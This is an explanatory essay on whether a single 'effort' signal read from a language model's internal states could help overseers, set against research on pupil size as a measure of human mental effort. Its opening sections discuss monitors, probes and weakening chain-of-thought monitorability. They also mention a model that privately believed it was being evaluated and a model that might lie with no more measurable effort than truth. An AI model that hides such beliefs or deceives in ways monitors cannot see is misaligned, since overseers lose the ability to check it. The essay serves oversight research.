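# What a single effort or arousal signal can tell overseers about a neural network

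## What would an effort signal measure, and why would overseers want one?

An effort signal is a single number that an observer computes from a neural network while it runs and takes as a sign of how hard the network is working. Psychologists use the pupil of the eye in a similar way, since it widens when a person does demanding mental work. Researchers have proposed several candidate signals for large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the model's internal state vector as a measure of "reasoning intensity". *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses how late in the network a prediction stops changing. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) lists more, including the total change in the internal state over an answer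 and a score modelled on kinetic energy.

Such a number would appeal to an overseer, meaning any person or system responsible for checking what an AI model is doing. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number is available at each token. An overseer could plot it along a whole answer and set an alarm at some level, without having to interpret anything the model wrote. It would also take very little extra computation, because the network computes its internal states anyway.

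Monitoring models in 2026 usually depends heavily on interpreting what they write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. AISI's testing indicates that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening.

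Actions alone give overseers little evidence. In the experiments reported in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that also saw the reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning spelled out a link to a cue in the prompt that the answer left out. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what outsiders could verify about running models, notes that written reasoning does not always represent the computation behind the answer, and that OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

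A network's internal states sometimes hold information that its text lacks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers audited the model with a tool that turns internal states into readable descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which means a monitor with only the transcript would have had no evidence of this.

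Laboratories already read models' internal states, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one chosen property in those states. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts probes at the bottom of a stack of monitors, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that now guard Gemini against misuse. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, and it can fail when inputs differ from its training examples. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

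The main advantage of an effort signal over a probe is that it needs no labels. The lack of labels is also the reason for caution, because nothing links a vector's length to a particular behaviour in the way that fitting on labelled examples links a probe to cyberattacks.

(The low cost is real, though engineers still have some work to do. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that the same input gives slightly different internal values when the batch size or the numerical precision changes. And *Undercurrent* (2026) describes how serving software mixes tokens from many users in one pass and reshuffles them at every step, so a monitor has to keep track of whose token it is reading.)

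### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all of the proposals concern transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer starts by giving each token in the text a vector, a list of numbers that in large models is thousands of entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l)

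Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector that the transformer holds for one token after layer l. In each update, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so the hidden state is a running total of the layers' contributions so far.

Before a layer uses the hidden state, a normalisation layer rescales it. One common version divides every entry by the square root of the average squared entry. If the hidden state is (3, 4), the average squared entry is 12.5, its square root is about 3.54, and the rescaled vector is about (0.85, 1.13). A hidden state of (30, 40) gives the same result. So the next computation receives the vector's direction but almost no information about its size.

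The size of the hidden state still matters indirectly, because the larger it is, the less a given update can change its direction. An update of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state turns it by about 11 degrees if the hidden state has length 5, but by about 1 degree if it has length 50.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs all the layers again to choose the next token.

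### Norm, output entropy and attention entropy

Each of these three numbers comes from a different point in that process.

The norm is the length of the hidden state:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The norm of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the norms of (5, 0) and (−4, 3) are also 5. The norm does not record a vector's direction, yet probes work largely by detecting directions in the hidden state. Each layer also has its own norm, so giving a token a single norm requires choosing a layer or taking an average across layers.

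Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. For the two-word vocabulary above, with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, the entropy is about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the two words were equally likely and 0 if one of them were certain. Chen and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging the entropy over all the generated tokens.

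Attention entropy applies the same formula to a different set of numbers. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, and each head distributes weights that sum to 1 over the tokens available to it:

H = −Σ a(j) log₂ a(j)

where a(j) is the weight on token j. A head that puts weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on three tokens has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A head that puts everything on one token has an entropy of 0. The maximum grows with the length of the text, from 3 bits with 8 tokens to 10 bits with 1,024, so a rise over the course of a long answer may reflect nothing more than the length. And since every head in every layer yields its own value, an overseer who wants one number has to average over hundreds or thousands of them.

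### Five things that "effort" may mean

The formulas are exact, but the term "effort" is used much more loosely. In the literature on language models, it and its near-synonyms refer to at least five different things: the difficulty of the input, the amount of arithmetic performed, the revision of a prediction across layers, uncertainty about the answer, and the engagement of a specific process such as checking or deceiving.

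The difficulty of a task is different from the effort a model puts into it. Psychologists make the same distinction between task demand, which is how much a task requires, and effort, which is how much someone actually puts in. A model that responds to an unsolved mathematical problem with a one-line refusal has been given a very difficult task but makes very little effort. Human intuition is also a poor guide to what is difficult for a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to work out how networks compute, gives the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the kind used with clock times) through Fourier transforms, where a person would simply add and carry.

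Chen and colleagues use effort in the sense of revision across layers. They apply the final matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a provisional prediction at each depth. They count a token as "deep-thinking" if its prediction comes close to the final one only in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. In their example answer, the predictions for words like "and" and "is" settle early, while those for what follows an equals sign settle late. This measures when a prediction forms. That a late-forming prediction should be called effortful is a further claim, which they introduce with the words "we posit".

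Uncertainty can vary independently of effort and difficulty. A model asked to name a playing card at random should have high output entropy, although the task is easy. A model may also write the last digit of a long derivation with near certainty. Researchers interpret output entropy differently, too. Zhang and colleagues treat high entropy as a marker of the critical steps of reasoning, where several continuations compete. Chen and colleagues treat low entropy as confidence, and in their tests it went with more accurate answers, with an average correlation of 0.57 across eight model variants and four benchmarks. Both may well be right, since the first claim is about where in an answer the reasoning happens and the second is about which answers are correct. But an alarm for high entropy would then go off both for careful reasoning and for answers that are probably wrong.

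Overseers mostly care about whether a specific process is engaged. Sharkey and colleagues include among their field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, and "dangerous" here refers to the content of that cognition. A model might deceive a user with no more difficulty, revision or uncertainty than when it tells the truth, particularly if the lie is short and the model has produced many like it. A model that double-checks a dosage before giving medical advice might score high on every measure.

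### Arithmetic that the operator can count

Perhaps the most natural meaning of effort for a machine is the amount of arithmetic it does, and this is where networks differ most from bodies. Whoever runs a transformer's hardware can count its operations, and can do most of the counting in advance. Psychologists have to look for outward signs of effort because nobody can count the operations a person's brain performs during a sum.

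Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. In a dense transformer, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the cost of a token is roughly

C ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (width)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, width is the length of the hidden state and context length is the number of tokens in the text. The 2 in front of N stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

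A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, one of the shapes that Kaplan and colleagues discuss, has about 1.47 billion parameters of this kind, so the first term comes to 2.95 billion operations per token. With 1,024 tokens of context, the second term, for attention, adds 0.16 billion, or about 5 per cent. The two terms are equal at 19,200 tokens, and beyond that the attention term is larger. The computation per token is therefore far from constant for agents that work through very long transcripts.

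The amount of computation needed to process a token does not depend on its content. Neither term in the formula refers to the token's meaning, and multiplying by zero takes the same operation as multiplying by any other number. The last word of a nursery rhyme takes as much computation as the decisive step of a proof if both are at the same position in the text. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) calculates the computation for each generated token from the shape of the model, the length of the prompt and the token's position in the output. Published formulas differ somewhat, mainly in their treatment of attention, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows, but these differences concern only how operations are counted.

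Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. A router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. The models in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) use 8 out of 256. The choice of experts varies with the content, but the number of experts and the amount of arithmetic stay fixed.

Some models, however, give some tokens more computation than others. Early-exit models stop partway through the layers when a token seems to need no more processing. Looped models pass the hidden state through the same layers several times. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained transformers in which a router scores every token and only the highest-scoring tokens go through a given layer. The rest skip it unchanged. In one of their best configurations, alternate layers processed 12.5 per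 cent of the tokens. The router score is probably the closest thing a language model has to a built-in effort meter, since it determines which tokens get more computation. But even here the operator can log which tokens went through which layers, so no proxy is needed.

The same holds for reasoning models, which use more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. The operator can count these tokens, though a higher count does not necessarily mean better or harder thinking. An overseer outside the company may not have access to the counts, but will not have the hidden states either. Anyone who can compute a norm of the hidden states has access to the machine running the model, and can measure its computation directly.

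So an effort statistic is redundant as a measure of computation spent, and is worth having only if it measures something else. The first question is whether it tracks effort in any of the other senses once things like position and length are held fixed. The second is whether it identifies a process, so that an overseer who sees a high reading can infer what the network is doing. Critics of brain imaging call this step reverse inference. A signal could do well on the first question and badly on the second. If the norm rose equally with every kind of hard reasoning, it would be a good measure of hard reasoning, but an overseer couldn't use it to tell a model checking a proof from one working out a complicated lie.

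## What does pupil size show about mental effort?

Pupil size is probably the best bodily sign of mental work that psychologists have found. Lowenstein had noticed by 1920 that pupils widen when people think (Beatty, 1980, *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload*). But pupil size became a common measure of effort only after a handful of experiments in the 1960s.

### Multiplication, digits and tones

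In 1964 Eckhard Hess and James Polt gave five people four multiplication problems to solve in their heads and filmed their pupils. For each problem, they compared the pupil's average diameter over the five frames before the question with its average over the five frames before the answer. The pupil grew by 10.8 per cent for 7 × 8 and by 21.6 per cent for 16 × 23. The sample was tiny, and critics complained that Hess drew conclusions from average dilations without statistical tests.

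The main result has held up. De Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, repeated the experiment with 182 students, who pressed a key on reaching each answer. Their pupils were about 4 mm wide at rest, and at that width Hess and Polt's percentages would come to about 0.4 and 0.9 mm. Harder problems again produced more dilation in the seconds before the answer, and a higher maximum. But they produced less dilation three seconds after the problem appeared, so a single reading at that point would have put the problems in the wrong order of difficulty. This is probably because a student given 7 × 8 is already answering by then, while a student given 16 × 23 has barely started.

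In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured people's pupils during a memory task in which they knew, to the second, how much each person had to hold in mind. In the version that Beatty (1980) describes in *Pupil Dilation as an Index of Workload*, people heard strings of three to seven digits, one per second, waited two seconds and then repeated the string. Their pupils widened slightly with each digit, were widest during the pause, and narrowed as they spoke. Longer strings produced wider pupils during the pause. Pupil size rose more steeply with four unrelated words than with four digits. Pupils widened most when people had to add 1 to each digit before repeating the string, so that 3916 became 4027.

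A year later the pair ran a similar test with hearing. People heard an 850 Hz tone and, four seconds later, a comparison tone, and had to say whether the second was higher or lower. Their pupils widened only slightly when the tones differed by 30 Hz, but widened a lot when the tones were identical and neither answer could be right. For differences in between, dilation rose roughly in line with the error rate.

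Hard tasks might still widen the pupil for some reason other than the work they involve, so Kahneman, Beatty and Pollack looked for a measure of the work that didn't depend on the eye's muscles. They had people do the digit-adding task while watching a rapid series of letters for a K. If the main task took up more of a person's capacity at some moments, the person should miss more Ks then. *Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) reports that the misses rose and fell in much the same way as pupil size, which lagged slightly behind. A 10 per cent drop in the chance of spotting a K corresponded to about 0.2 mm of dilation. People missed many Ks in the pause, when they were neither listening nor speaking, which suggests that the thinking itself caused the misses. They also missed Ks when they looked through an artificial pupil of fixed size, so the misses weren't an optical effect of dilation.

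This experiment is, I think, worth more than several further demonstrations that difficult sums widen the pupil.

### From eye to number

A demanding task widens the pupil by up to about 0.5 mm, according to *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, whereas changes in lighting can widen it by about 6 mm. The pupil also drifts and fluctuates when nothing in particular is happening. To find the small response to the task, researchers subtract a baseline from each trial and average over many trials:

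response(t) = (1/n) Σ [dᵢ(t) − bᵢ]

Here dᵢ(t) is the diameter at time t in trial i, bᵢ is the average diameter shortly before the task begins in that trial, and n is the number of trials. Suppose the baselines in three trials are 4.00, 3.80 and 4.10 mm, and the diameters two seconds into the task are 4.35, 4.05 and 4.50 mm. The differences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 mm, so the response at two seconds is their average, about 0.33 mm. Averaging largely cancels fluctuations unrelated to the task, because they raise the diameter in some trials and lower it in others. If these fluctuations are independent across trials, averaging nine trials reduces their typical size to a third.

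Researchers often reduce the curve to its peak. O'Bryan, Kemball-Cook and Song warn in *Deconstructing the task-evoked pupillary response* that the baseline diameter, the speed of dilation and the time of the peak can all affect the peak's size. Beatty was less concerned about baselines because Bradshaw's experiments had found that the size of the response did not depend on the baseline over a wide range. He concluded that researchers could compare responses in millimetres across laboratories. Percentages are riskier in any case, because a 0.4 mm dilation is 13 per cent of a 3 mm pupil but 8 per cent of a 5 mm pupil.

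The pupil's response is fairly quick for a bodily one. When Beatty had people listen for faint sounds, their pupil size differed between trials with and without a sound in under a quarter of a second, and dilation peaked at about 600 milliseconds. In harder tasks, dilation can build for several seconds. A reading therefore reflects what the person was doing slightly earlier, and may combine the effects of several steps of the task.

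Lighting needs the most care, because almost anything on a screen changes it. In *Pupils Dilate More to Harder Vocabulary Words than Easier Ones*, Gangopadhyay, Fulford and colleagues (2024) kept the room's lighting constant while students looked at four pictures and heard a word that matched one of them. One group heard the word after one second. The baseline was the average pupil diameter in the half-second before the word, and the test period ran from two to four seconds. A second group saw the same pictures but heard the word only at four seconds, so any earlier difference between easy and hard trials had to come from the pictures. Researchers can also address the problem by presenting the same task both aurally and visually. In *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan did this for multiplication, digit recall and a vigilance task.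 They controlled for every known visual influence on the pupil and found similar patterns of dilation in both formats.

### Kahneman's theory and its three tests

*Attention and Effort* made these results part of a theory in which people have a limited capacity for mental work and can divide it among activities. Effort is the capacity in use at a given moment. Kahneman treats effort as one kind of arousal, but distinguishes it from the arousal that drugs or loud noises cause because effort depends on what people are doing rather than on what is happening to them.

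Kahneman compares the mind to an electricity supply. Someone who switches on a toaster decides to have toast, but the toaster determines how much power it draws. In the same way, people decide to do a task, but the task largely determines how hard they work. Kahneman suggests comparing two tasks, first multiplying 83 by 27 in your head and then remembering 7, 2, 5, 9 for ten seconds while imagining that your life depends on it. You probably can't work as hard on the four digits as you did on the multiplication.

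According to Kahneman, a good physiological measure of effort should pass three tests. It should rise and fall with difficulty within a task, be higher for more demanding tasks, and show differences in how much effort people put into the same task. In 1973 he thought pupil size passed the first two tests, but he had little evidence on the third. In an influential 1982 review, Beatty concluded that it passed all three.

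The digit experiments are good evidence on the first test. For the second, Beatty put peak dilations from several laboratories on one scale. Holding seven digits in mind produced one of the largest dilations, a little under 0.6 mm. Multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers produced about 0.5 mm, and multiplying single digits about 0.3 mm. Judging whether two letters were the same produced the smallest, well below 0.2 mm.

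The scale also roughly agreed with earlier measurements of how tasks interfere with each other. Understanding a complicated sentence dilated the pupil about as much as holding four digits in memory, so people should be able to hold another two or three digits before the tasks interfere. In earlier experiments by Alan Baddeley, people could hold only one or two digits without understanding such sentences less well.

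Some of the rankings are odd, though. Recalling one's own phone number produces a large dilation. When people learn pairs of words, their pupils can dilate four to six times as much when they recall a pair as when they try to memorise it. Holding five digits in memory, which is easy, widens the pupil more than following a long spoken message. Kahneman's explanation is that effort depends on how hard someone is working at each moment, rather than the total over a task, and that time pressure increases it. Digits fade from memory within seconds unless a person keeps rehearsing them, while someone listening to a lecture is mostly free of that pressure. This is plausible, but it means that pupil size does not measure difficulty in the everyday sense. The evidence on word puzzles was also mixed. Kahneman cites Bradshaw for finding no effect of difficulty on dilation, while Beatty cites Bradshaw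 for finding one.

Comparisons between people are the weakest of the three. In her doctoral work with Beatty, Sylvia Ahern found that students with higher test scores showed smaller dilations on the same multiplication problems, which suggests the problems were easier for them. Van der Meer and colleagues later found the opposite with a test of reasoning by analogy. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were faster and more accurate and showed larger dilations. Perhaps people do well at practised arithmetic by working efficiently and at unfamiliar puzzles by working harder. Whatever the reason, a wider pupil in one person than in another could mean less skill or more commitment.

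### Demand or effort?

Almost every result so far could mean that pupil size tracks either the demands of a task or the effort a person puts into it. People usually try harder when a task demands more, so a signal that tracks one will generally track the other. Researchers who infer effort from the difficulty of the task, and then cite pupil size as confirmation, are arguing in a circle.

Kahneman never says exactly what effort is. In *Is Attention Really Effort?*, Bruya and Tang (2018) take him to mean an increase in the brain's use of energy above some threshold, and they argue that the evidence does not support him in equating effort with attention. People pay close attention to games and hobbies and often find it restful.

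Most later experiments have studied cognitive control, the ability to override habit and impulse in pursuit of a goal. Psychologists often divide it into updating working memory, switching between tasks, and inhibiting automatic responses. Greater demands on any of the three usually widen the pupil. In the n-back, a typical updating task, people judge whether the current letter matches the one shown n letters ago, and their pupils widen as n increases. Pupils also widen when people have to switch tasks, although fewer experiments have tested this. The Stroop task tests inhibition by asking people to name the ink colour of a word, and their pupils widen when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue.

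Researchers can separate effort from demand by holding the task constant and testing whether greater dilation goes with better performance. If dilation reflected only the task's demands, there would be no obvious reason for it to predict performance. Wang and colleagues asked people to look away from a target when it appeared. Within the same person and condition, wider pupils during preparation went with faster eye movements. Rondeel and colleagues compared people on a 2-back task and found that those whose pupils widened more made fewer errors.

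In the Stroop task, however, Rondeel and colleagues and Laeng and colleagues found that the people whose pupils responded most to conflict were also slowed most by it. Here the pupil response seems to reflect demand, since the task is harder for people who are bad at it. Defenders of the effort account reply that these people may be trying harder, without much success, to make up for poor inhibition, or that good performers need less effort because they are efficient.

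The effort account can therefore explain why wider pupils go with better performance in one task and worse performance in another. It can explain more results than the demand account, but that also makes comparisons between people a weak test of it, because hardly any result would count against it. Comparisons within a person are more persuasive, since age, eye colour and ability stay the same from trial to trial. But people may have been more alert on some trials than on others, which could have widened their pupils and sped up their eye movements without any extra effort.

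### Overload, reward and giving up

A cleaner test is to raise the demand until people can no longer meet it. Peavler gave 14 people strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits to remember. Their pupils widened until about the seventh digit, close to the usual limit of short-term memory, and then levelled off while the digits kept coming. Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996), in *Pupillary responses index cognitive resource limitations*, used the same three lengths with 22 students and found that dilation levelled off near the limit and then declined under overload. Levelling off might only mean that the pupil could widen no further. The decline is harder to explain if pupil size tracks demand, because a string of 13 digits demands more than a string of 9. In Kahneman's account, the supply of effort also falls behind as demand grows, and he noted that some overloaded systems deliver less in total.

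The vocabulary experiment had a similar result without placing a heavy load on memory. Medium and hard words both widened the pupil by about 0.06 mm more than easy words did, with no significant difference between medium and hard. Yet the students chose the right picture for 93 per cent of the medium words and only 45 per cent of the hard ones. A student who has never come across "cupola" can't find its meaning by trying harder, so extra effort may not help much with the hard words.

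Errors don't reliably show that people have given up either, because people can also fail while trying hard. *Pupillary size change as correlated with mental activity* (Hope, 1971) found that pupils were larger for harder multiplication problems when people answered correctly, and smaller when they answered wrongly. That would make sense if many of the wrong answers came from people who had stopped trying. Among the hard vocabulary words, however, pupils dilated slightly more for wrong answers than for right ones (0.29 mm against 0.28 mm in the group that heard the word early).

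Reward offers another way to separate the two, since it can change how hard people try without changing the task. Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska offered ten cents on some trials and two cents on others. The larger sum had a marginal effect on the pupil in an easy task and none in a harder one. This is part of why Kahneman thought that the level of effort depends on the task rather than on people's intentions, though he called the experiment far from conclusive. *Pupil size as a biomarker of cognitive (dys)functions*, a 2025 review by Castellotti, Castaldi and colleagues, describes a different result that Bijleveld and colleagues got in 2009. Larger rewards widened the pupil more, even when they appeared too briefly for people to notice, but only when the task required considerable effort. If money widened pupils just because it is exciting, it should have done so in the easy task too.

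### Motivational intensity theory

Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory makes sense of much of this pattern. It holds that people avoid wasting effort. They put in as much as a task requires, provided that success seems possible and is worth that much to them, and otherwise they withdraw. In simplified form:

effort = D if D ≤ min(C, M), and close to zero otherwise

D is the effort that success requires, C is the most the person believes they can manage, and M is the most they consider the outcome worth. Suppose a person believes they can manage 9 units of effort (C) and considers a small prize worth 4 and a large prize worth 8 (M). If a task requires 3, they put in 3 for either prize. If it requires 6, they put in 6 for the large prize and almost nothing for the small one. If it requires 10, they give up no matter how large the prize is.

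So a larger prize should make no difference to an easy task but a large difference to some hard ones, which is roughly what Bijleveld and colleagues found. The theory is also consistent with the null result for the harder task in the earlier experiment, if two cents and a wish to be helpful were already enough to justify the work. It also explains why an impossible task does not always reduce effort. The people who compared two identical tones presumably didn't know the question had no right answer, so they had no reason to stop trying.

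Like Brehm, Kahneman thought that people can stop working whenever they like, and that the task sets their effort only while they continue. Brehm's theory adds an account of when they will stop.

Researchers who test the theory have relied mainly on the heart. They prefer to measure the pre-ejection period, which is the time from the start of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract until blood begins to flow out to the body. It lasts about a tenth of a second at rest and gets shorter when the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, make the heart contract more forcefully. Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla (2008) gave people a memory task at one of four levels, from easy to impossible. The heart's response grew with difficulty across the three levels where success was possible, but was weak at the impossible level. Systolic blood pressure, the peak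 pressure with each beat, followed the same pattern.

This is stronger evidence that effort and demand are separate than most of the pupil experiments provide, because the researchers chose an impossible level to test a case where a prediction based on demand alone would be wrong. It doesn't show that pupil and heart measurements reflect the same thing. Kuipers and colleagues have developed a way to estimate the pre-ejection period on single trials, so researchers should be able to record both during the same task and see whether the two responses weaken together when people give up.

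### What the experimenter already knows

Castellotti and colleagues accept the classic result that pupil size varies with the mental effort people put into tasks of different difficulty. They also conclude that the many processes known to widen the pupil most likely have arousal in common, which includes reactions to threats and rewards as well as to hard thinking. Long stretches of demanding work can even shrink the pupil, as people tire and their attention flags. Castellotti and colleagues still consider pupil measurements highly discriminating, especially when combined with a suitable task.

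Pupil size can reveal mental effort mostly because of how experimenters design the task. In a study the review cites, Lisi and colleagues gave people the same sights and sounds throughout and asked them to do either one task or two. Pupils widened more with two tasks, whichever sense the additional task involved. It is reasonable to attribute the extra dilation to divided attention because the experimenters kept everything else the same.

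This is a forward inference, from a process the experimenter has set up to the signal it should produce, and good laboratory evidence supports it. If healthy adults in steady light hold six digits in mind instead of three, and keep trying, their pupils will on average widen more. The reverse inference, from signal to process, has no such support. On Beatty's scale, holding four digits in mind and working out whether "B is not followed by A" is true of a pair of letters would both dilate the pupil by roughly 0.4 mm, and Beatty could tell them apart because he had assigned the tasks.

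## What else changes pupil size and other measures of arousal?

Many things besides mental effort can widen the pupil, so a wider pupil is a sign of effort only if nothing else has widened it. *Pupillometry as an integrated readout of distinct attentional networks* (Strauch, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces changes in pupil size to five factors: light, focal distance, alerting (becoming more awake and ready), orienting (reacting to something new) and the executive functions that direct thought. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* (Peinkhofer, Knudsen and colleagues, 2019) reviews 258 studies, mostly on thinking and emotion. The table combines the two papers' lists.

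| Cause | Usual effect on the pupil | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Narrower in brighter light | A lamp comes on |
| Focal distance | Narrower for near objects | Looking from a window to a book |
| Imagined or implied brightness | Narrower for bright, wider for dark | A picture of the sun |
| Emotion | Mostly wider, though disgust can narrow it | Violent scenes, familiar music |
| Surprise | Mostly wider | An unlikely outcome |
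| Orienting | Narrower or wider, depending on the stimulus | A pattern changes direction |
| Movement | Wider | Pressing a key |
| Effort | Wider | Mental arithmetic |

Perceived or imagined brightness can change pupil size even when the light reaching the eye stays the same. Some drawings can look either bright or dark, and a viewer's pupils narrow or widen as their perception switches. Imagining a dark scene widens the pupils, and hearing "lamp" narrows them compared with hearing "night". In *Modulation of the pupillary response by the content of visual working memory*, people held two stimuli in memory with nothing to look at, and their pupils changed according to which one they expected to be asked about.

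Orienting complicates experiments because the pupil reacts to changes in colour, pattern or motion even when overall brightness is constant. Nobody knows why some stimuli narrow the pupil and others widen it. Very small differences between stimuli can also mislead experimenters. Strauch and colleagues warn that the amount of eye-white in photographs of faces can affect the pupil, so an experimenter who compares frightened faces with calm ones may be measuring a difference in brightness.

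Lying can also dilate the pupils. Peinkhofer and colleagues list four studies that found this, along with nine for mental arithmetic and others for attractive faces, alcoholic drinks, smells and political candidates. Someone whose pupils widen under questioning may therefore be lying, but they may also find the question hard or like the person asking it.

### Three routes to two muscles

All of these causes change pupil size through the same two muscles in the iris. The sphincter narrows the pupil and is controlled by parasympathetic nerves, which are most active when the body is at rest. The dilator widens the pupil and is controlled by sympathetic nerves. The pupil can widen either because the dilator pulls harder or because the sphincter relaxes. *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data* describes experiments that separated the two muscles' effects by testing people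 in the dark or by blocking one set of nerves with drugs. After an alerting stimulus, the sphincter's relaxation accounted for an early part of the dilation, at 600 to 900 milliseconds, and the dilator accounted for a later part, at about 1,200 milliseconds.

In a 2020 review, Siddhartha Joshi and Joshua Gold traced three routes by which the brain influences the muscles that control pupil size. Each route runs through a small cluster of nerve cells deep in the brain.

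In the reflex to light, the pretectal olivary nucleus receives signals directly from the retina and passes them to the Edinger-Westphal nucleus, which drives the sphincter. The pretectal olivary nucleus also receives signals from brain areas involved in more complex visual processing, according to the summary in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, a study of drivers. These signals may help explain how imagined brightness can affect the pupil. The response to near objects seems to bypass the pretectal olivary nucleus and start at the Edinger-Westphal nucleus.

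The superior colliculus combines sights, sounds and signals from the frontal cortex, and coordinates orienting, which means moving the eyes, head and body towards whatever is new. Electrically stimulating it in monkeys widens the pupil sooner than stimulating the locus coeruleus does, which suggests that it lies closer to the muscles that control the pupil.

The locus coeruleus is the brain's main source of noradrenaline, a chemical that helps regulate alertness, and releases it almost everywhere in the brain. The leading hypothesis is that its signals reach the iris through the hypothalamus, the spinal cord and then the sympathetic nerves.

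Strauch and colleagues match alerting to the locus coeruleus and orienting to the superior colliculus, and suggest that executive functions act through both. If that is right, effort has no separate route to the pupil. The two routes also interact, because the locus coeruleus sends signals directly to the superior colliculus. Strauch and colleagues see this as a strength, because it makes the pupil an "integrated readout" of attention. But the size of a dilation then doesn't show how much each process contributed. A dilation of 0.3 mm could come entirely from effort, or 0.1 mm could come from effort and 0.2 mm from a noise in the corridor. Timing can help to separate these contributions, because orienting responses start slightly before those linked to alertness. Researchers can fit a model that adds up responses with different time courses, but they need to know what happened and when.

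### Recordings from the locus coeruleus

Many researchers have used pupil size as a stand-in for activity in the locus coeruleus, which is too small and deep to record easily in people. In monkeys, locus coeruleus cells tend to fire before the pupil widens, by 335 milliseconds on average in recordings by Joshi and colleagues, cited in *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation*. Stimulating the locus coeruleus also widens the pupil.

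Megemont, McBurney-Lin and Yang (2022), in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*, studied how much one can infer about this activity from a single dilation. They recorded individual cells in the locus coeruleus of seven mice while the mice reported touches to a whisker, and grouped each cell's spikes into bursts. On average, the more spikes in a burst, the more the pupil widened over the next few seconds. A straight line fitted this relationship well in 13 of 19 recordings, but the steepest line was about four times as steep as the shallowest.

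They then tested how well the peak pupil size after a burst could be told apart from pupil sizes picked at random, using the AUC, which is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only bursts of at least five or six spikes reached their threshold of about 0.75, and fewer than 10 per cent of bursts were that large. Inferring activity from pupil size gave a similar result. Large, rare dilations were good evidence of strong activity, but the number of spikes before dilations of the same ordinary size varied widely.

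A single cell may not represent the whole locus coeruleus, so the pupil might still track the whole better than it tracks any one cell. Megemont and colleagues tested this by using pulses of light to activate, by their estimate, hundreds of cells at once. The cells they could follow across sessions responded similarly each time, but identical pulses produced different average pupil dilations in different sessions, sometimes only hours apart. These differences persisted under anaesthesia. Dilations also varied about as much within a session as between sessions.

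This may be partly because the relationship depends on the animal's state. Pupil size rose more steeply with the number of spikes in sessions where the mice detected more touches and responded with less bias, perhaps because other brain systems also widen the pupil when a mouse is engaged. *Decoding the brain state-dependent relationship between pupil dynamics and resting state fMRI* found that, in anaesthetised rats, the pupil was coupled with different chemical signalling centres in different trials.

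A more ambitious use of pupil size is to infer which mode the locus coeruleus is in. According to adaptive gain theory, the locus coeruleus has moderate background activity and strong bursts when an animal concentrates on a task, and high background activity and weak bursts when the animal is looking for something better to do. Researchers have taken a small baseline pupil with large responses as a sign of the first mode, and a large baseline with small responses as a sign of the second. *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy* (Thompson, Joshi and Gold, 2026) compared the pupil and locus coeruleus patterns in awake monkeys and found that neither predicted the other.

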